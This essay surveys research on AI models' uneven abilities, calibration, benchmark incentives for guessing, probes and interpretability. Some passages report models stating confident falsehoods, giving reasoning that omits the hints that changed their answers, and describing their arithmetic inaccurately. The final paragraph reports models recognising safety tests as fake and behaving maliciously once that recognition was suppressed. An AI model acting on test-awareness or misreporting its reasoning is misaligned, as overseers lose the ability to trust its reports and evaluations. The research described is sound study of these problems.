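The errors on ClockBench also come mainly from misreading the dial, a narrower weakness than the scores suggest. According to The Decoder, models in the first round of tests that read a clock correctly almost always added hours or converted time zones correctly too. Their accuracy also depended on the dial, from 3.2% with Roman numerals to 23.6% on clocks without a minute scale. A person who can read one of these clocks can usually read the other, but a tester who used only simple dials would have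 overestimated how well the models read clocks.

### What might cause the gaps

One proposed cause is the way models receive text. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as two or three tokens, each represented by a number, so the letters are not in the input. The model can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Numbers are also split. 3913 may arrive as "391" and "3", which makes it harder to line up the digits for a sum. Splitting text into tokens might help explain why GPT models failed some very easy anagrams, though Zhou and colleagues did not test that. It can't explain why models misread clocks, or why o1 got the easy version of the Linda puzzle wrong.

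Errors may also depend on how often something appears in the training data. Image generators provide a clear example. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10 because buyers find it attractive, as Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When the request didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When he asked 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, all three clocks were right in only 34%. Describing the positions of the hands did not help. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the figure to 75%, so the models could often draw the hands in other positions but defaulted to the usual one.

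Unfamiliar wording can have a similar effect on language models. The AI Index includes a planning test in which researchers scrambled the descriptions of the problems without changing the logic. Of 45 problems about stacking blocks, DeepSeek R1 solved 19 with the original descriptions and 3 with the scrambled ones, while GPT-5 fell from 21 to 12. A conventional planning program solved 28 either way. But Gemini rose from 21 to 28, so familiar wording can't fully explain the results.

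Too few pictures of unusual clocks in the training data might also explain the ClockBench results, as Safar has suggested. In a 2025 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty has less to do with training data than with combining several visual cues. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a shortage of data, because a more varied set of images might have worked better.

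The later stages of training may add to the unevenness. Developers can automatically reward a model for working code or a correct number, but not for good judgement about a customer's complaint, so models may improve faster at programming and mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training could increase jaggedness, and propose measuring jaggedness before and after it. Zhou and colleagues write that developers want high benchmark scores, which a model can achieve by solving more hard questions without becoming reliable on easy ones.

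There is better evidence that this training changes how models fail. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models in the Nature study came in two versions, one of which had been trained further. Across these pairs, the further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. According to Zhou and colleagues, feedback has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. Training on such feedback would make a model less likely to produce "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

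### Whether the gaps will close

People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with a spreadsheet and still understand surgery. Morris and colleagues account for this in their index by comparing models with groups of people, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. On this view, jaggedness depends partly on the standard of comparison, and human abilities might look just as jagged if models were the standard.

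Employers are used to people having uneven abilities. A hospital manager knows from experience that a surgeon may need help with a spreadsheet but can read the clock in the operating theatre. Employers have much less experience with models, and what they learn about one model may not apply to its replacement.

The more optimistic reply is that the gaps are closing. When Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. A year later, Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Max read 66.7% correctly, compared with 90.7% for people. If this continues, clock reading will soon be a poor example of what models can't do.

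Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone had made it a benchmark. That is plausible, though general improvements in how models process images could also explain it. If he is right, models that have improved on clocks may not have improved on tasks that nobody has tested, such as reading the particular gauges in one factory. Fu's artificial clocks also failed to help with real photographs, which is another reason not to assume that an improvement will carry over.

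Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. If a model persistently fails on one in a hundred of a firm's easy requests, a random test of 100 easy requests has a 37% chance of including none that the model fails. In that case, the firm would see a perfect score, and its employees would have less reason to check the answers.

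## Asking the model how sure it is

Rare errors would do less harm if the model gave some warning of them. A firm that gets a hundred answers a day could check the few with low confidence and use the rest. This works only if the model's confidence is usually lower when its answer is wrong. There are several ways to measure that confidence, and they can give very different results.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

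A model assigns a probability to every token it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the model divides the probability among many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer, so a low probability for one of them may only mean that the answer can be worded in other ways.

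Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But the percentage is itself generated text, and it may have little to do with how often the model is right. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes WorldVQA, Moonshot AI's set of 3,500 questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 47.4%, but it stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, whether its answer was right or wrong. Its average confidence was therefore at least 33 points higher than its accuracy, even if it stated 0% in all the other cases.

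Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, though any one of these answers alone could have passed for knowledge.

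Comparing answers requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

p_k is the share of answers in group k. Ten differently worded replies that all give Paris as the answer form a single group, so the entropy is 0. If six replies give one date, three give another and one gives a third, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. Ten different dates give 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten replies. Without the grouping, the ten Paris replies would also score 3.3 bits.

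A second model groups two answers together if it judges that each implies the other. Language models have sometimes based this judgement on shared words, so the grouping can be wrong too. Semantic entropy also doesn't help with persistent errors, because ten identical misreadings of a gauge have an entropy of 0.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues take the definition from A. P. Dawid, who proposed a standard for weather forecasters in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

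To measure how far a model falls short, testers sort its answers by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with the confidence stated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 points. On WorldVQA, Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 had the lowest calibration error of any model, at 37.9%.

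The model in the table got 71 answers right. If another model also got 71 right and stated 71% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the firm could not use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

The firm needs right answers to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The perfectly calibrated model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The overconfident model in the table scores 0.64, so it is the more useful of the two.

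Poor calibration is also easier to fix. A firm that kept these records could treat "95%" as 80% and "80%" as 70%, at least while new questions resembled the old ones. But if right and wrong answers come with the same figure, adjusting that figure can't separate them.

Further training can damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which are based on token probabilities. The model was well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

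### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

Some of a model's false statements come from mistakes in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none.

They begin with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this imaginary test are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that:

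error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration in the probabilities the model gives to whole statements, not in any confidence percentage it states.

When a birthday never appears in the training data, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the others, so the error rate when judging is high. There are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small. Training also keeps δ small, because a model that consistently gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. The error rate when generating must therefore be high.

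The theory also gives an approximate minimum error rate for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A finished product can still avoid hallucination entirely, for example by answering only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise responding "I don't know."

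A calibrated model that hasn't learned a person's birthday will spread its probability over many dates, and sampling will then pick one. The reader sees only that date, stated confidently, without the probabilities that would show the uncertainty.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found that the probabilities small models assign to text can reflect what they have learned even when their written expressions of doubt do not. They trained one model only on Classical Chinese and gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, averaged 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones. But the model expressed doubt less often on unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than on familiar ones (8.3%). In the old texts, officials often open with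 "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, so the model had learned the phrase as a formula.

The comparison of 3.5% with 8.3% is weak evidence because it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run. The perplexity result held in six of eight models, and none of the eight expressed uncertainty in its output. The largest had 1.56 billion parameters and none was further trained on feedback, so the experiment concerns what text prediction alone produces, not how a current assistant behaves. Higher perplexity also does not prove that a model can recognise a falsehood, because an invented event combines names and places that seldom appear together, which could itself raise perplexity.

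### Why guessing pays

Developers use the later stages of training partly to reduce such inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

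OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The researchers propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold t. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

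q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into q − t, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when q is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, a model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers. With a 70% chance, its expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain.

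Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, telling Grok 4 about the scoring raised its average score from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

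These studies show that the models were overconfident and that instructions can partly correct this, but not how much of the overconfidence comes from benchmarks, because none of them compared models trained under different scoring rules. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, and a company can reward abstention in its own training however public leaderboards score it. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

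### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent test with such a penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models being tested have no search tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks the answers.

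Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number partly correct, i the number incorrect and a the number of abstentions. The three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Two imaginary models, each with 100 questions and no partly correct answers, show how the measures can disagree:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
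|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% | 30 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40 |

Model A's hallucination rate of 75% means that when it couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one three times out of four. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are false, which is 30 out of 90, or 33%.

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which may not suit every buyer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, model A scores 60 − 30L and model B scores 50 − 10L. Model A is better if L is below 0.5, as it might be for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, and model B is better if L is above 0.5.

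When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. A low hallucination rate didn't guarantee good results either. Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

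Scores have risen a lot since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores. Models did about equally well on the public and private questions, which suggests that memorising the public ones did not inflate the results.

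The top models resemble the imaginary pair. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who chose between them on accuracy would pick Fable 5.1, which gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

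### Riddles and the missing "I don't know"

Progress on one test doesn't mean that models abstain when they should on others. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,191 riddles in 51 languages from native speakers in 62 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate", which refers to 9 November, the date the Berlin Wall fell. Germans write the day before the month, so they write that date as 9/11. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, one of 28 models got it right, and seven answered with the attacks on the Twin Towers.

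The prompt asked the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. They did so in only 0.80% of the 132,940 responses that native speakers or simple rules scored (the newspaper gives 0.7%), and no model did so in more than 3.81% of cases. The native speakers judged 24.19% of the responses to be made up or irrelevant. This figure is approximate because they often disagreed about what kind of error an answer contained.

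Riddles encourage guessing, and this prompt mentioned no penalty for a wrong answer, so models may abstain more often in a clinic or a law office than they did here. But many businesses also tell a model to say when it doesn't know, and this study suggests that the instruction may have little effect on its own. Adding web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points, perhaps because the search results reinforced familiar associations with the riddle's words.

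### Explanations as self-reports

A model's account of its own reasoning is another kind of self-report. A lawyer who reads sensible reasons for an answer will probably trust it more, but those reasons may leave out what determined the answer. For example, if the prompt's layout affected the answer, an explanation that covered only the subject of the question would miss that effect.

Researchers can measure such omissions by supplying the cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the team checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may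 differ on harder tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its steps.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal what influenced its answer, as it did when GPT-5.2's reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified problem included a memorised setting. When the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is much weaker evidence that the factor played no part. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a model's recommendation should change the postcode and rerun the case several times instead of asking the model.

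### What confidence signals do well

Agreement between answers is a simple signal that removes many errors. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave the first answer. If not, it abstained. The published scores imply these results, as percentages of all the questions:

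| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones. Of the remaining answers, 87% were right, up from 72%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, from 55% to 63%. The check takes three requests instead of one and discards some right answers. That may be worthwhile for a firm that can send the doubtful cases to a person, but not for a service that has to reply at once.

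The check also gives a rough estimate of how many errors are persistent. GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of the questions when it answered once, and on 14% of the questions it gave two wrong answers that were judged consistent. Some of those pairs may have matched by chance, and a check with more answers would probably catch them. To catch the rest, a firm needs evidence from outside the model's answers, such as a document to check them against or a probe that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

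## Looking inside the model for knowledge

A model's internal calculations may reveal persistent errors that don't show in its answers. They may also show whether the model reached a right answer by a general method or by looking it up, as Ned Block's imaginary machine does. A program that stores the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers would score the same on a test of two-digit sums as a program that adds the digits and carries. Only the second program could also add three-digit numbers, and anyone who read both programs would know that without further tests.

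Training a language model produces billions of parameters but no explanation of what they do, so nobody can read the model's knowledge directly from them. Researchers can extract partial information, for example by checking whether a particular fact is present or by tracing one calculation from input to output.

### Activations and probes

A model processes text in layers, each of which calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer after the first builds on the activations from earlier layers, and the model turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. A small model might have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, because the model usually spreads a piece of information over many numbers.

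A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. She gives the model thousands of questions, each with a proposed answer, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

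Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is right, w is a list of weights (one for each activation) and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, not the model. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions about different facts, because the probe might have memorized the facts it was trained on. Researchers also prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

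Another check is to run the probe on an untrained model. In a study of taxi routes described below, a probe identified the current street intersection from a trained model's activations 91% of the time. With an untrained model, the figure was 10%, so most of the information the probe read came from training.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than they state. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers to a question above wrong ones:

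K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a plausible wrong answer

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score.

The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score was a linear probe. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

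| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when they are scored by its probability of "True", and in all eight when they are scored by the probe.

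The full experiment tested three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, by pairing its right answer with a wrong one it had also produced.

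The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Repeated sampling is the usual way to show that a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance, but it would have missed all of these cases.

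Some of these cases may be luck. The Volvo question had only four wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. The overall gap may also partly reflect the choice of external scores. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible external score, but they tested only three. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the "True" question used none. A better prompt might close some of the gap.

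The practical gain so far is small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked one in only about half of those cases. Its scores are also hard to use as a warning. A firm that accepted only answers with a probe score above 0.5 would have rejected both right answers about the Volvo.

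Probes and outputs also give different measures of how well models grasp language. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using pairs of sentences that differ slightly. Training a model to follow instructions improved its performance as measured by outputs but hardly changed the competence that the probes measured. Under both methods, the models did better on the form of language than on its meaning.

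### Whether the pieces fit together

A model may hold many correct facts about a subject that don't add up to a consistent whole. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a start and a destination, followed by moves such as north or east. The models never saw a map. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

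The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Almost every turn it gave was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from the model's activations. By those measures, the model had learned the street map.

Legal moves are weak evidence, however. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is seldom full. The researchers therefore looked further ahead than the next move. Two journeys that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. If the journeys have reached different places, some continuation should be possible from one and not the other.

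On the test with journeys to the same place, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-route model scored 0.50. On the test with journeys to different places, the shortest-route model recognised 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished those places, while the random-route model recognised nearly all of them.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others passed over the streets in between. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to Manhattan's actual layout.

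They then forced the models off their routes by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of this at each step, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The training journeys averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate roughly a third of journeys would have included a detour. About the same share of routes failed, so the model probably failed almost every time it was forced to take a detour.

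The model trained on random routes completed 74% of its journeys when the chance of a detour was 75% at each step, despite its impossible map. An incoherent map is therefore a reason to test a model under unusual conditions, but it does not show that the model will fail under them. Training on varied routes also prepared a model for detours far better than training on the best routes did.

Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set but not after the other. It scored 0.21 on this test, where a consistent solver would score 1. The best of the eight models tested, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53.

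### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses, the distance between them and a constant. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

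The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict forces. If it already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. But given 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

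Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the search returns some formula even when predictions follow no law, so the five formulas may only mean that the predictions were bad. Either way, near-perfect forecasts of position did not show how well the model would do on a closely related task.

A smaller experiment gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 moments. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers to be estimated were forces, so the experiment tested whether the models would recognise that Newton's law applied, not whether they could state it.

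In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the orbit model's design was partly to blame. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from the model's representation of those tokens (R² of 0.86), and without accurate positions the model could hardly calculate distances.

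Researchers trained new models on simplified orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each model could see. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions and the force are enough to calculate the next position, while fitting an ellipse requires seeing more of the orbit. The ellipse-fitting models made better predictions.

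So a model may have a coherent method other than the one its testers looked for. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model using forces would work better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

They also relied on probes, which can't show what information a model uses. In both kinds of model, probes could read the ellipse and the force at least fairly well. But as Vafa and colleagues note, when activations contain several descriptions of the same situation, a probe can't show which one determines the output. A hospital might find that a probe can read a patient's kidney function from a model's activations, even though the model doesn't use it when suggesting a dose. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

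### Tracing one calculation

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have followed some of a model's calculations step by step. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes their method, which first replaces parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. This component represents the activations as a combination of features, which each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer. They can check the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

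*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. A teacher would accept that explanation, but it doesn't match the calculation the researchers traced. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to add separately.

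The method in the graph combines a small table for last digits with an estimate that only has to be close enough to pick out one number with that last digit. This differs from both a table of every sum and the procedure taught in school. The features for last digits also appeared in unrelated texts, such as one where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. That is better evidence of a general ability than a list of correct sums would be, but it only covers small numbers. For long numbers, the estimate would have to be much more precise to give the right answer.

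Few behaviours have been examined this closely. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

### Reading concepts the model has not written

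A newer method gives up the full graph in return for something quicker to read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. They measured how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

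J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ)

The model's last step converts activations to token scores. Applying that step to new activations multiplied by J shows which words those activations make the model more likely to write at some point. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one of them.

In one experiment, the researchers told a model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model's output contained only the sentence. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

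The researchers also changed the model's activations. When told to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer. When they swapped the soccer component for the rugby one and left everything else unchanged, it answered "Rugby". Across many such tests, swapping the part of a concept's representation that the lens could read put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs 59% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation did so 5% of the time, although that part contained about 93% of the variation. These results show that the model's answer depended on the information, which a probe alone can't show.

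But a model may use a concept even when the word for it doesn't appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage set in the past, it kept to the past tense, yet "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. The lens also handles only concepts that a single token can express, and its results for the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

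### Comparing models with the brain

Some researchers judge a model's activations by how closely they match human brain activity. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned the brains of 30 people as they each read 108 sentences. Some sentences used almost the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

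*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared how similar brain activity was for each pair of sentences with how similar the sentences were according to various computer models. The main ones included five language models, one of them from OpenAI, that turn each sentence into a single list of numbers. A hybrid method used GPT-4 to label who did what to whom, then compared the words in each role separately. Methods that tracked roles in this way matched the brain activity more closely than the language models' lists of numbers did.

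Those lists suggest that language models represent roles quite differently from people, but GPT-4's labels indicate that a language model can identify roles well enough to help explain brain activity. The two kinds of evidence came from different models, though, and the study did not examine GPT-4's activations. Reducing a sentence to one list may also discard details that a model keeps for the separate words.

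Comparing a language model's activations with brain activity can also miss information that the activations contain. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) predicted brain activity from models' activations and found that the predictions relied on the meanings of words and made little use of word order. The activations may therefore contain information about word order that such comparisons miss. A model also doesn't have to resemble a brain to apply a concept correctly.

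### Could an internal test certify understanding?

Optimists think that internal evidence could eventually uncover things that no set of test questions can. Gurnee and colleagues say their lens reveals reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The lens has shown a model detecting a bug in code it was reading and identifying search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In some safety tests, the lens's output included words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in tests it would have passed on its original answers alone.

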